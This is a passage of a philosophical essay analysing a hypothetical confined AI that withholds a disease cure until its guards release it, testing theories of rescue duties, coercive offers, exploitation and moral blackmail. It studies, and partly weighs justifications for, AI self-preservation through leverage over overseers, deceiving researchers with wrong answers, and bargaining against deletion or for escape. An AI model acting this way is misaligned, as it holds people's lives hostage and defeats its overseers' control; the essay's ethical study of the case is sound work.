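If the AI is a moral agent, the most obvious reason to think it owes the patients the cure is the duty of easy rescue. Rulli and Millum give the standard version, in which you have a moral duty to prevent a serious harm to someone else if you can do so with minimal sacrifice. The usual example is a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond and would only get their own clothes wet.

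The example comes from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote while millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. Singer defended a stronger principle, that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Many bioethicists accept only the weaker version. But Rulli and Millum doubt that the duty is limited to minimal sacrifices. They describe a man who could save a child on a railway line by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train, and note that many people think he would have to do it.

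If the AI loses nothing by disclosing the cure, both versions of the duty require it to do so, and we don't need to settle how much a rescuer must sacrifice. The AI only has to produce some text, so it gives up less than the passer-by, who at least ruins her clothes.

Rulli and Millum also worry about how far the duty extends. A researcher who must give malaria drugs to a sick trial participant could also treat people in the next village, and then the one after that. *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001) addresses a similar problem by separating a strict duty to rescue from a looser duty to help the needy, which is usually thought to leave us some choice about whom to help and when. The AI's patients are numerous and far away, like the needy, but the AI doesn't have to choose among them because the same message would help them all. That makes its position closer to that of the passer-by at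 the pond. A duty to share a cure it already has doesn't imply that the AI must spend its time looking for others.

If the AI helped cause the patients' situation, it owes them more. Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish between duties that come from having contributed to someone's plight and duties that come only from being able to help. People with the first kind of duty may have to make large sacrifices, and others may compel them to. In the obstruction case, the AI would therefore owe the patients the cure even if disclosing it required a large sacrifice.

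Some libertarians deny that there is any duty of easy rescue, because they think we only have to avoid harming people. Others accept the duty but doubt that the person in danger has a right to be rescued, which was also the difficulty with the $10,000 rescue. If the second group is right, the AI's silence would be wrong but wouldn't violate anyone's rights. Its proposal would then be wrongful on Haksar and Berman's test, but not a threat on the rights version of Wertheimer's test.

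### Ownership, consent and bargaining power

The AI might object that the cure is its own work, and we usually let people decide what to do with what they make. But property rights tend to give way in emergencies. If the only rope near a drowning man belongs to someone else, most of us would use it and discuss payment later. Wójtowicz, Dominiak and Wysocki argue that the duty to rescue takes precedence over a third party's property rights without extinguishing them. If the AI has rights over the cure that survive the emergency, it might have a claim to credit or some other reward after the patients have been treated, but it wouldn't be entitled to withhold the cure until it was rewarded. The AI would also still have the formula after sharing it, whereas the rope's owner has to do without the rope while someone else uses it.

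The AI might also say that it never agreed to work for anyone. This would matter if the duty came from a contract, but the duty of easy rescue applies to all moral agents, including a passer-by who never agreed to look after children. Agreement does affect how much someone has to give up. In *How Much for the Child?* (2012), the rescuer has promised nothing to the child, who is a stranger, and Barry says that a promise or a special role would fairly uncontroversially increase how much she must give up. An AI that had freely taken on the role of a doctor would therefore owe its patients more than a bystander would. In the changed-terms case, the AI has been doing some of a doctor's work, but its makers probably gave it that job without asking.

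The AI's best objection is that disclosing the cure may mean giving up its only way of getting out, because the guards would no longer need to offer anything in return. If staying confined is a serious loss, disclosing the cure is more like sacrificing the sports car than ruining some clothes.

If losing a chance to bargain counts as a burden of rescue, then hardly any rescue is easy. A man who wanted $10,000 to save a drowning swimmer could say that a free rescue would cost him $10,000. We don't usually accept this, because he had no claim to the money and could get it only because the swimmer was about to drown. In the standard case, nobody is wronging the AI by confining it, so it has no claim to release either.

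The other problem is that the AI needs to be something that can lose out. Semler points out that an agent without consciousness might have duties and still lack moral standing. If nothing can be good or bad for the AI, confinement doesn't cost it anything that we need to weigh against the patients' lives. (Some views of moral standing don't require consciousness, and on those views its losses might count.)

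A more careful version of the objection concerns all the AI's disclosures taken together. Thomson (2021), in *Relief from Rescue*, argues that when people have many opportunities to help at little sacrifice, the total sacrifice is relevant to what they may do. An AI that keeps discovering cures and has to give each one away will never have anything to bargain with. But this doesn't help the AI much in the standard case, because it has no right to sell any cure for its freedom, however many it discovers.

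The guards might also plan to delete the AI as soon as they have the cure. If deletion would be as bad for the AI as death is for a person, disclosure would no longer be an easy rescue. On Singer's principle the AI might still have to disclose the cure, because losing one life is hardly comparable to losing 1,000 a day. But on most other views we don't have to die to save strangers. The standard case doesn't include this danger, so if the AI is a moral agent and the duty of easy rescue exists, it probably owes the patients the cure, and its proposal is a threat on the moral baseline. The same is true of the changed-terms case.

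### The company with the patent

Drug companies also withhold life-saving medicines from people who don't meet their terms, and many people think the companies are entitled to. For example, a company with a patent on a medicine that is cheap to make might charge more than some patients can pay. If the company is entitled to refuse those patients, perhaps the AI is entitled to withhold its cures.

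The case for a duty to supply is much like the case for rescuing the child. The medicine already exists, and each extra dose costs the company very little. A patent is a privilege that governments grant because they expect it to benefit the public, so holding a patent doesn't settle what the company morally owes. Taxpayers may also have funded some of the early research.

The main argument against such a duty is that somebody has to pay for research, and the price of a drug covers the trials and all the drugs that failed. If companies had to give away whatever worked, investors would stop funding them, and future patients would die for lack of new medicines. It also seems unfair for the company that developed a medicine to bear the whole cost of supplying it while people who did nothing about the disease pay nothing. Rulli and Millum's account of institutions suggests a way around this, because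 public institutions can spread the cost of a rescue over many people. A government could buy the medicine for patients who can't afford it, though Rulli and Millum think duties of rescue cover only rescues at relatively low cost.

The argument about research funding doesn't work for the AI. Releasing it wouldn't pay for any trials. Other people paid for its chips and electricity, so any claim to repayment based on investment belongs to them. Someone could still argue that an AI that gets nothing for its cures will stop looking for them. That might be a good reason to reward it in some way, but it's a weak reason to let it choose its reward while people are dying.

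A patent also leaves the public with more than the AI does. Applicants have to publish how their invention works, and the patent expires, usually after 20 years. Many governments can let other firms make a patented medicine without the owner's consent, such as in a health emergency. The guards can't do anything similar, because only the AI knows the cure. The AI is more like a company that keeps its formula secret and won't sell anyone the medicine for any amount of money.

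So anyone who thinks the company must supply its medicine should say the same about the AI, and people who defend the company mostly rely on facts that aren't true of the AI. A stronger claim, that the cure already belongs to the people who paid for the AI, is less convincing if the AI has moral standing. Parents and taxpayers pay for a scientist's upbringing and education, but they don't own what she discovers. Even if the people who paid for the AI don't own the cure, the AI may have a duty to share it.

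### The jailed doctor

The wronged-prisoner case is harder, because the AI has a claim to what it demands. Imagine a government has jailed a doctor on charges it knows to be false. An epidemic breaks out in the town, and only she knows how to treat it. She tells the guards she will treat the patients if they free her and not otherwise.

If the imprisoned doctor had to examine each patient in person, her saying that she can't treat them unless she is released would mostly be a statement of fact about what she can do from a cell. To match the AI's position, suppose she could write the treatment on paper and the guards would deliver it, but she refuses to write it unless they let her out.

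One answer is that the prisoner must write down the treatment, because she owes it to the patients and they didn't jail her. Someone who has just been robbed still has to pull a drowning child out of a pond, even if the child is the robber's. The guards have wronged her, so she has a claim against them, but she can press it without using the patients, for example by protesting or refusing to work for the prison.

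The opposite answer is that she may refuse, because the guards have put her in a position where helping the patients means giving up a chance at freedom. Unlike the man who wanted $10,000, the doctor has a right to what she is asking for, and the sheet of paper may be her only way of getting it back. The guards could also get the patients treated by freeing her, which they already ought to do. It seems unfair to require her to make up for their wrongdoing by giving up her best hope of ending it.

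Thomson's point about the total burden is much stronger here than in the standard case. Suppose there is a new epidemic every month. If the doctor has to write down each treatment, the government can keep her in her cell indefinitely and still get everything it wants from her, so her duty to the patients would help keep her in prison. An AI that made discoveries every day would be in this position almost at once.

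For a single treatment that the doctor already knows, the first answer seems better, because the patients would lose their lives, while she would lose a chance of freedom that the guards might not have given her anyway. But her freedom matters enough that this isn't an easy rescue, so people who think the duty covers only easy rescues can consistently say that she may refuse. The second answer becomes more plausible as the demands on her continue. At some point she could reasonably say that she has done her share, although it's hard to say where that point is when so many people would die each time she refused.

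The doctor also has a stronger duty than the AI in one respect, because she chose a profession and the AI didn't. According to Rulli and Millum, her profession requires its members to give emergency help even when they are off duty. If we are unsure whether the doctor must write down the treatment, we should be at least as unsure about the AI.

Whether the wronged AI is making a threat depends on how the injustice affects its duty to provide the cure. If the injustice outweighs the duty, the AI doesn't owe the patients the cure under these conditions, and its proposal is an offer on the moral baseline. If the injustice only excuses the AI for breaching the duty, the proposal is still a threat, though the AI is less to blame for making it. And if the AI has moral standing but isn't a moral agent, the guards are wronging something that owes nobody anything, as they would be if they locked up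 a child who knew the formula.

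## Can a proposal that leaves everyone better off still be coercive or exploitative?

If the AI doesn't owe anyone the cure, its proposal in the standard case is an offer by most of the tests discussed so far. The guards lose nothing by refusing, and if they accept, the patients live and the AI goes free. Many people would still feel the AI had forced the guards to accept, and some philosophers would agree. They think a proposal can be a coercive offer, one that improves someone's situation and also coerces them. Others would say the AI is only exploiting the guards.

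### Two factory owners

Zimmerman tries to explain coercive offers without relying on anyone's rights or duties. He imagines a man on an island with two factories, where all the jobs are terrible. One factory owner kidnapped him from the mainland, where he could have had much better work, and abandoned him on the beach. The next day this owner offers him a job so that he won't starve. In a second version, the owner of the other factory, who had no part in the kidnapping, reaches him first and makes the same proposal.

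The castaway would rather work than starve, so Zimmerman counts both proposals as offers. He also grants that both owners exploit the man by offering such bad terms. But he thinks only the kidnapper coerces him, because coercing people means limiting their freedom, and the other owner has merely profited from a limit that someone else imposed. On this account, an offer is coercive when two things are true:

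- There is another starting position, feasible at the time, that the recipient would strongly prefer.
- The proposer prevents the recipient from having it.

The AI in the standard case is like the second owner. The guards would much rather start with a cure freely available, but the AI isn't preventing that, since other researchers can go on looking for one. So the AI is at most exploiting the guards, like a seller in another of Zimmerman's examples who charges an outrageous price for penicillin after an accident has destroyed everyone else's stock. If the seller had quietly bought up all the penicillin, Zimmerman would say that he coerces his customers.

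In the obstruction case, the AI is closer to the kidnapper. Its wrong answers are the reason nobody else has a cure, so its offer is coercive even though refusing it would leave the patients no worse off than they are today. This avoids the worst result of the predicted baseline. It also doesn't matter that the AI didn't cause the disease. Zimmerman thinks an offer is coercive when someone removes the life jacket from a non-swimmer's boat, waits for the boat to capsize by itself, and then offers the man an easy rescue in return for his life savings.

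The result of Zimmerman's test depends on how much harm the wrong answers did. Suppose the disease was so difficult that human teams would have needed at least another fifty years to cure it. The AI then wasted the researchers' time but didn't deprive today's patients of a cure, so the test gives the same result as in the standard case.

The wrong answers might also have been honest mistakes. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a suspect with heroin trafficking and later offer him a plea deal. One believes he can prove the charge and thinks of the deal only afterwards. The other has a weak case and brings the charge to scare the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, although he isn't sure that intention always matters. An AI that misled researchers by accident could compare itself to the first prosecutor until it noticed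 its mistake. If it then bargains without correcting answers it knows are false, it is misleading the researchers on purpose.

### Does this make every offer coercive?

Alexander, in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983), objected that by this test nearly every offer is coercive. If a university offers him $10,000 a week to teach, he would rather write cheques on its bank account, and the university actively prevents him. Similarly, the guards would rather copy the cure out of the AI's memory than accept its offer, and if the AI has encrypted the cure, it is actively preventing them.

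Zimmerman therefore needs to separate preventing people from having something from merely not providing it. Alexander sees three ways to do this. The difference between acts and omissions won't work, because the innocent factory owner also acts when she stops the castaway from emptying her safe. An appeal to her right to the safe would work, but it brings back the moral notions that Zimmerman wanted to avoid. The remaining option is a comparison with a world that doesn't contain the proposer. She counts as preventing people from having something only if they would have had it in that world. By this test, the AI prevents a cure in the obstruction case but not in the standard case.

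Zimmerman accepted something close to this in *More on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983). He explained that a proposer prevents people from having something, in his sense, only by stopping them from producing it themselves or getting it elsewhere. Refusing to hand it over, or stopping others from taking it, doesn't count. If the castaway starts building a boat from loose material on the beach and the second factory owner has her men smash it, she coerces him too. Similarly, an AI that gives researchers wrong answers is preventing them from finding cures themselves, while one that encrypts its notes is only stopping them from taking its work.

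Zimmerman thinks some refusals do count as prevention. Suppose a factory owner is about to sell his factory, then backs out when he learns that the buyers are workers who want to run it themselves. Zimmerman thinks this owner prevents the workers from escaping their position, because he would normally have made the sale. The AI in the changed-terms case would normally have answered the question, so its offer seems coercive for the same reason, although the AI used to give its answers away rather than exchange them for something.

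This case partly supports Alexander's suspicion that morality would come back into the analysis. The material on the beach belonged to nobody, but the cure is stored on the laboratory's computers. Who owns the cure determines whether guards who decrypt it are taking something from the AI or reading their own files. Zimmerman can classify the obstruction case without settling that question, but he has to settle it to say whether encryption counts as prevention.

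### The millionaire's offer

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought an offer could be coercive without involving any prevention. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he describes a mother who can't afford the treatment that would save her child's life. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she will have sex with him. He didn't make the child ill, and his offer gives the mother an option she didn't have before. Feinberg still thought the offer was coercive, because her only alternative to complying is an unacceptable consequence.

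The mother's case is very close to the guards'. Both she and the guards are deciding about someone else's life, and the only one who can help wants something they have strong reasons never to give. The main difference is that she would give up something of her own, whereas the guards would also be accepting a risk on behalf of other people.

Feinberg measured coercion by the pressure on the recipient's will, which we can write as a difference between two utilities:

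pressure = u(complying) − u(refusing)

Zimmerman uses the same quantity in one of several conditions. A proposal is coercive only if the difference reaches some threshold, though he admits that he can't say exactly where it lies. He is unsure, for example, about someone who demands $199 and will otherwise throw ink on a $200 blazer. The guards' case clearly meets the threshold if they think that the deaths are far worse than releasing the AI. The pressure depends only on what they face now, so it is equally strong in the standard and obstruction cases.

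Critics reply that this turns every very attractive offer into coercion. Wertheimer and Zwolinski's *Exploitation* (2001) mentions a doctor who proposes life-saving surgery for a reasonable fee. The patient has no real alternative, yet the doctor doesn't exploit him, and it is just as hard to believe that she coerces him. The problem is at least as old as Hume, who thought that a wounded man must keep his promise to pay a surgeon, even though it isn't very different from a promise to a robber (Guzmán and Munger, *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, 2020).

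Feinberg held that both of the recipient's options must be unwelcome, which excludes some attractive offers, such as a splendid job offer to someone who is already comfortable. The surgery still meets his condition, because the patient dislikes paying and dislikes dying much more.

Oddly, the measure also makes the AI's offer more coercive when the AI asks for less. If it asks for an hour of computing time instead of its freedom, complying becomes easier, the gap between the two outcomes grows, and the pressure increases. We seem to be disturbed by what the millionaire asks for and by his willingness to profit from a child's illness, neither of which is a form of pressure. This may be why Tretyakov (2018), in *Power Conferring Legal Rules as Coercive Offers?*, describes Feinberg as equating coercion with exploitation.

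### Who has the stronger position?

McGregor (1985), in *A Critical Analysis of "Coercion" and its Application to Contract Law*, argues that comparing a proposal with the recipient's current situation might be legitimate in a perfectly competitive market, where no seller has much power over anyone. In other markets, she argues, coercion can arise when the side that starts out stronger uses its position to exploit the deprivation the weaker side will suffer by not complying. Unlike a surgeon with many competitors, who has little power of this kind, the AI has no competitors.

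If the talks stall for a month, the AI spends another month in confinement and 30,000 patients die. By that comparison, the AI is in the stronger position, so on McGregor's account its proposal is coercive even in the standard case.

But the guards control the AI and can cut its computing power, retrain it or delete it. Deletion isn't a very believable threat while the AI is the only source of the cure, but cutting its computing power might be. The guards are also personally safe, so they can hold out longer than the patients could if they were negotiating for themselves. If the AI cares about what the guards can do to it, the advantage could move to them.

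The guards could then be the ones coercing the AI. If they speak first in the wronged-prisoner case and say, "We will release you if and only if you give us the cure," they are using their control over the AI's freedom to get something from it. This fits McGregor's conditions if the AI is the weaker side. It also fits Zimmerman's, because he holds that the slave owner's proposal is coercive even if someone else enslaved the slave, as long as the owner prevents him from freeing himself.

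Zimmerman's test ignores rights, so it gives the same result whether or not the confinement is justified. That seems wrong to many people, and Zimmerman was unsure about a similar case, in which an owner takes back a stolen car and then offers it to the thief in return for an unpleasant task. McGregor's conditions at least don't allow both sides to coerce each other in a single bargain, because only one side can be the stronger.

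Economists call a market with one seller and one buyer a bilateral monopoly. Guzman and Munger (2013), in *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange*, argue that exchanges in competitive markets are just even when one side is desperate, but that some exchanges in bilateral monopolies are neither just nor truly voluntary. The bargain over the cure is plausibly one of these, because neither side has anyone else to trade with.

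### Acting on someone else's will

Garnett thinks philosophers disagree about coercive offers because the word "coercion" has two uses. Sometimes it refers to a wrong, and then it depends on rights, as in his example of the two pharmacists. At other times it refers to being subject to another person's will, which makes a person's life worse in one respect even if nobody has violated any rights.

Coercion of this second kind needn't reduce anyone's options. Garnett imagines a prisoner who has been in jail so long that life outside terrifies her. During a riot, another prisoner threatens to beat her up unless she escapes, and she does. She now has far more options than before, but the other prisoner has plainly coerced her.

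The guards who release the AI are subject to its will, in the way that matters here, if three conditions hold. First, they release it because they believe that doing so is their only way to avoid something bad enough. Second, the AI got them to act by helping to make this true or by making them believe it falsely. Third, the AI wants to be released at least partly for reasons other than those that move the guards to release it.

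Guards who can't bear to let the patients die meet the first condition. The AI meets the second by making release a way to save them, much as the buyer does in Garnett's example of a starving man who sells a kidney for $1,000. The third condition usually holds too, because the guards want to save the patients and the AI wants to get out. But if the guards in the wronged-prisoner case had become convinced that the confinement was unjust and would have released the AI anyway, they would share its reason and wouldn't be acting on a foreign will.

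Guards who refuse aren't coerced in this sense, and Garnett thinks standing up to people who try to control us has some special value. He doesn't claim that this value usually outweighs the downsides of defiance. Here the guards would enjoy the value of defiance while the patients suffered for it, so that value is at most a weak reason to refuse. Some critics also doubt that any kind of coercion is purely non-moral, since people who complain of being coerced normally mean that someone wronged them.

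Garnett and Zimmerman disagree about whether the AI's offer becomes less coercive if the AI asks for less in return. Garnett says that the starving man would be just as coerced if the buyer paid him a million dollars, although it would be much harder to say that the buyer exploited him. Zimmerman's 1983 reply holds that the less exploitative an offer is, the less coercive it is, because people with good terms have less reason to attempt a risky escape. If the AI in the obstruction case asked only for computing time, the guards would have little reason to prefer rebuilding the lost research, so on Zimmerman's view the offer would be less coercive. On Feinberg's measure, asking for less would increase the pressure on the guards.

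### Taking too much of the gain

We can ask whether the AI's terms are fair without settling that dispute. Wertheimer and Zwolinski describe a hardware store that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. Customers who pay $30 are better off than without a shovel, but worse off than if they had paid the normal price. Wertheimer thinks such a deal is exploitative when one side takes an unfairly large gain.

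The cure differs from the shovel because the patients' need gives the AI its power, but the guards must meet its terms. The AI can make them do so only because they care about the patients, and it would have nothing to exploit if they were completely heartless.

Most accounts of exploitation also require the exploiter to benefit, which distinguishes exploitation from abuse or discrimination. If nothing can be good or bad for the AI, it can't exploit anyone in this strict sense, although it might still achieve a goal at the guards' expense.

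Suppose the AI has no duty to disclose the cure, but it proposes a deal that the patients much prefer to its silence. A well-known puzzle about exploitation is how the deal could be wrong if it is better for everyone than silence, which would have been permissible. The nonworseness claim, which Wertheimer named but rejected, is that the deal can't be wrong if the proposer has a right not to deal, both sides benefit and consent, and nobody else suffers.

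The AI can't easily rely on this claim. If the duty of easy rescue applies to it, it has no right to stay silent, and releasing it may harm outsiders. But an AI that owed nobody anything and asked for something harmless would meet the conditions. Wertheimer and Zwolinski add that even then the claim could count against the AI, because it might show that silence is worse than we thought rather than that the deal is innocent.

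Faraci, in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (2019), defends the view that a deal can be wrong even if it leaves everyone better off. He imagines an employer who has no obligation to hire a poor man but hires him at a very low wage, although she could easily pay more. Faraci distinguishes this from charity, where it would be bizarre to say that people who give nothing do no wrong but anyone who gives a little must give 10% of their income. The employer and worker create a benefit together, and Faraci thinks fairness governs how they divide it, even if nothing required them to create it. By this reasoning, the AI might be free to stay silent, but not to bargain unfairly once it has decided to bargain.

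One might worry that this gives the AI a reason to say nothing, since silence would be permissible and an unfair deal wouldn't. Faraci can answer that the AI also has a third option, which is to propose fair terms. Outsiders don't have that option. A government that could only block the deal, and couldn't improve it, would have to choose between an unfair cure and no cure. Faraci thinks outsiders in this position should let the deal go ahead, even though the proposer is acting wrongly. (If a ban would make the AI settle for less, it could be worthwhile, but we have stipulated that this AI won't.)

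The guards' agreement does not show that the terms are fair. Someone who owes you $100 and offers $50 still owes you the rest, even if you take the $50 because you can't get more. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, however, argues that in many standard examples of exploitation the consent is probably valid, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, those deals aren't wrong.

### What would a fair price be?

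Judging fairness by whether the benefits are divided equally gives absurd results when a life is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) gives the example of a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values his life at $1 million, he gets 99.9% of the benefit, so by this standard he is exploiting the seller. The patients would likewise be exploiting the AI, whatever it charged.

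Wertheimer and Zwolinski find it more promising, though not free of problems, to ask what the price would be in a competitive market with well-informed buyers. Locke had a similar idea. He thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100, but he allowed a merchant to charge everyone more for corn in a town close to famine. The cure has no normal price, so we have to imagine two AIs that both have it and want something in return. Each could win the guards over by asking for less than the other. Their demands would fall until they barely made up for the effort of disclosing the cure, which for an AI is close to nothing.

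A supplier's costs and risks can justify a higher price. An article in *Justice* discusses a rule of Jewish law that protects people in distress who promise a boatman an excessive fee. The rule doesn't apply if the circumstances make the boatman's work more expensive or more dangerous, or if a supplier has invested in the necessary skills. The AI can't easily claim the exception for skills, because other people paid for its training, but it might be able to claim the one for danger.

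Suppose first that the AI asks for more computing time. If it needs the time to finish writing out the cure, it is only asking for what the task requires. If it wants some for its own projects, it is asking for a small benefit in return, and the guards could grant it without much harm to anyone unless the extra computing power would help the AI escape. This is hardly exploitation. It might still be a threat, because if the AI owes the patients the cure, even a small demand is like the corrupt pharmacist's demand for $50.

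A guarantee against deletion is easier to justify when the AI has reason to fear that the guards will delete it once they have the cure. The guarantee then covers a risk that disclosure creates, as the boatman's extra charge covers the risk of a dangerous crossing. That argument supports a promise not to delete the AI because it has disclosed the cure, but not a promise never to delete it for any reason, which would bind the guards even if the AI later turned out to be dangerous. If the guards never planned to delete it, the guarantee is a benefit that the AI gets only because people are ill.

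Of the AI's possible demands, full release is the least related to what it gives up. Disclosing the cure doesn't worsen its confinement, apart from the lost chance to bargain, and a second AI with the same cure could make a better offer by asking only for computing time. In the standard case, the AI is demanding far more than it could get if it had competitors, from people who can't get the cure elsewhere. *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* identifies the deepest wrong in exploitation as extracting excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse, and the AI's demand comes close to this. If the guards can reasonably refuse because release is too dangerous, the demand is still excessive, but the AI has less power to make them accept it.

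In the wronged-prisoner case, the same demand is much harder to call excessive. The AI would gain only what the guards already owe it, and creditors who use some leverage to collect a debt don't usually exploit the debtor. But the AI's leverage comes from the illness of patients who don't owe it anything.

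## Is the proposal moral blackmail?

A robber relies on his victim's concern for herself, but the guards are in no danger from the disease, so the AI relies on their conscience.

The difference matters because we are usually free to sacrifice our own interests. Someone who would rather take a beating than hand over her wallet may be foolish, but she does nothing wrong. Bazargan (2014) points out in *Moral Coercion* that people can lose this freedom when the harm would fall on others. If the guards have decisive moral reasons to release the AI, refusing is wrong, and they can't defend it as their own sacrifice because the patients would bear the loss.

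The two kinds of pressure can be hard to tell apart. Bazargan considers a parent who must rob a bank to stop a kidnapper from killing her child. She may have a duty to save the child, but she probably acts out of love, and Bazargan's account doesn't settle whether the pressure on her is moral. The mother in Feinberg's example, who could save her child by sleeping with a millionaire, is in much the same position, and so is any guard whose own daughter has the disease. Guards who have never met the patients are a clearer example of moral pressure.

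### Three definitions

Terrance McConnell's "Moral Blackmail" (1981) describes a blackmailer who tries to get someone to do certain acts by threatening to do something much worse. McConnell, as quoted by Bazargan, says that people who comply surrender their moral autonomy and become, in a sense, puppets. This description fits the AI only if staying silent counts as doing something and is much worse than the guards' releasing the AI.

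Keller (2016), in *Moral Blackmail and the Family*, defines moral blackmail as a wrongful strategy for forcing someone to perform an act by manipulating her circumstances so that it would be morally wrong for her to do anything else. This doesn't require a threat. Suppose a brother moves abroad so that his sister will have to look after their mother. The sister may now have only one decent option. He thinks moral blackmail is common in families, where it helps to keep women and girls doing most of the work of caring for vulnerable relatives. Because Keller's definition includes the word "wrongful", we would have to show that the AI has done wrong before we could call its proposal moral blackmail.

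Colburn (2025) gives the broadest definition in *Moral Blackmail*. People are victims of moral blackmail if they have to act in a certain way because another person has left them no morally acceptable alternative. This definition requires neither a threat nor an aim of getting something from the victim. According to Chokvasin's 2025 review of the book, Colburn applies the idea to climate change, where people alive today leave later generations with fewer acceptable choices. Presumably they aren't trying to get anything from those generations.

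For both Keller and Colburn, the proposal is moral blackmail only if something the AI did makes refusing unacceptable. Before the proposal, the guards in the standard case did nothing wrong by keeping the AI confined while patients died, since they had no way to save the patients. The proposal gives them a way, so it may have made keeping the AI confined wrong.

Making it wrong for someone to carry on as before can't be enough for blackmail. A neighbour who tells you that the child next door is choking makes it wrong for you to keep reading your newspaper, and nobody would call that blackmail. The neighbour only reports an emergency, whereas the AI lets an emergency continue until the guards do what it wants.

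Colburn faces a similar worry that if moral reasons can force people to act, ordinary moral obligations might seem to be blackmail too. As Chokvasin explains it, Colburn replies that people who do what is morally required usually act willingly, for reasons they have thought through, while victims of moral blackmail feel that they aren't really willing. The guards don't clearly belong to either group, because they would willingly save the patients but not willingly release the AI.

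The guards' jobs may also make them easier to blackmail. Keller (2018) argues in *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail* that fiduciaries, people with a duty to act on someone else's behalf, are open to a distinctive kind of moral manipulation. If the guards work for a public hospital, they may have to put the patients first when a private citizen would be free to stay out of it. But if their job is to protect the public from dangerous machines, their duty gives them a reason to refuse, and the AI has less power over them.

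### A choice between two harms

Bazargan gives the most exact definition, though he calls the practice "moral coercion". One person morally coerces another when the following are true:

- The coercer intentionally puts the victim in a position where he must choose between two harms, which would fall on different third parties.
- One of the harms is morally worse than the other from an impartial standpoint.
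- The coercer rules out the option of avoiding both harms, in order to motivate the victim to choose the lesser one.

"Choosing" a harm can mean committing it, enabling someone else to commit it, or allowing it. The guards would enable harm if they released the AI and it then hurt people.

In Bazargan's main example, a villain has taken fifty hostages and will kill them unless you kill one innocent person she has a grudge against. She expects you to do it because fifty deaths are worse than one.

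A coercer can also do this without making any demand. In another of Bazargan's examples, a villain grabs three children as human shields while she attacks someone else, so you can't shoot her without shooting them. Bazargan calls this passive moral coercion and classes the hostage case as active. The AI's proposal is active, since the AI tells the guards how it will respond to each choice.

One of Bazargan's footnotes describes a case closer to the AI's than holding a gun to someone's head. A bomb-maker has negligently lost a bomb. A woman who knows where it is proves to him that it will kill many people when it goes off, but she won't tell him where it is unless he first kills her enemy. Bazargan counts this as active moral coercion too, although the woman neither made the bomb nor put it there. Like the AI, she has information that would save many lives and threatens only to withhold it.

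The two cases differ slightly, because the bomb-maker is to blame for the danger, while nobody in the standard case is to blame for the disease. If the bomb goes off, Bazargan regards the bomb-maker as the one who commits the greater harm. The definition is awkward to apply to the standard case because he explains "allowing" a harm as failing to stop another agent from committing it, and a disease isn't an agent. He describes these explanations as simplifications, so we can probably extend them to cover guards who let a disease take its course.

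The proposal might also fit what Bazargan calls "partial" moral coercion. Suppose someone promises supplies for famine relief if you harm his innocent enemy, and many people will starve if you refuse. In full moral coercion, each of the two harms would wrong somebody. Bazargan calls this case partial because he assumes that people who don't give to charity don't wrong the hungry.

The answer in the standard case therefore depends on whether the AI owes the patients the cure. If it does, its silence wrongs them, and the proposal resembles the one about the lost bomb. If it doesn't, the proposal is more like the one about famine relief. I think the bomb is the closer match, mainly because the AI can save the patients by sending a message, whereas a donor has to give up supplies. But this argument relies on the duty of easy rescue, which some libertarians reject.

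Full moral coercion also requires that the guards would do harm by giving in. If the AI would be harmless once released, giving in wouldn't wrong anyone outside the bargain. Bazargan classifies a demand for $1,000 to spare an innocent person's life as only partial moral coercion for the same reason. The harmless AI's proposal would be closer to an ordinary ransom demand, and if the AI also owed the patients nothing, the proposal wouldn't even be partial moral coercion.

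### Why giving in must be the lesser harm

If releasing the AI would do more harm than the disease, the guards' conscience would lead them to refuse, so the AI couldn't use it to get out. This is why Bazargan requires that the harm the coercer wants be less than the harm that would follow a refusal. The villain with fifty hostages could hardly appeal to your moral principles to get you to kill a hundred people to save them.

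The guards therefore can't consistently say both that the AI is morally coercing them and that releasing it would be worse than letting the patients die. If the second claim is true, the AI may be trying to coerce them, but its demand gives them no moral reason to comply. Keller's and Colburn's definitions have a similar result, because if refusing is morally acceptable, nobody has made releasing the AI the guards' only acceptable option.

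The case is harder to classify if the guards are mistaken about the danger. Bazargan sets aside cases in which a coercer deceives someone into believing that he must commit a lesser harm to prevent a greater one. The AI is honest about the cure, but it might deceive the guards about what it plans to do once free. They could then release it, wrongly believing that this was the lesser harm.

Bazargan grants that people who believe in absolute prohibitions on causing harm have no reason to give in to this kind of pressure, even if giving in would make the world better. Guards who think they must never release a dangerous AI, however many people it could save, would therefore be immune to the pressure.

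### Using the guards' conscience against them

Bazargan argues that wrongful coercion involves "hacking" the victim's aims. The coercer puts people in a position where they would achieve their aims better if they didn't have those aims. A blackmailer couldn't exploit an adulterer who didn't care about keeping his affair secret. In the hostage case, the villain takes hostages because you care about innocent people, so your concern puts them in danger.

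It is less clear that the AI does this to the guards. If they didn't care about the patients, the AI in the standard case would have stayed silent and the patients would have died. Because the guards do care, the patients have some chance of getting the cure. The guards' concern may lead them to put other people at risk, but it hasn't made the patients worse off.

The same is true of the lost bomb. If the bomb-maker didn't care who died, the woman who knows where the bomb is would have no reason to bargain, and it would go off. We can say that she turns his concern against itself only if we compare her proposal with what she ought to have done, which is to tell him at once. Bazargan acknowledges that coercion needs some baseline and mentions Wertheimer's moral baseline as one option. So in the standard case, this part of his account again depends on whether the AI has a duty to disclose the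 cure.

The changed-terms case doesn't have this problem, because the guards' concern for the patients is the reason the patients don't already have the cure. If the guards had been indifferent, the AI would have had nothing to gain by setting a condition, and it would presumably have answered the question about the disease as it had answered all the others.

According to Bazargan, hacking someone's aims wrongs the victim only when the coercer does it for an end that wrongs the victim in some other way. But moral coercion can also be unfair, because the coercer relies on other people to follow a moral rule that she herself is breaking. The AI expects the guards to save lives when they can, even though it could save the same lives more easily. The charge of unfairness applies only if the AI is a moral agent. A machine without duties might still meet Bazargan's definition, which requires it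 to act intentionally, but it wouldn't be breaking a moral rule.

### Making the guards answer for the AI

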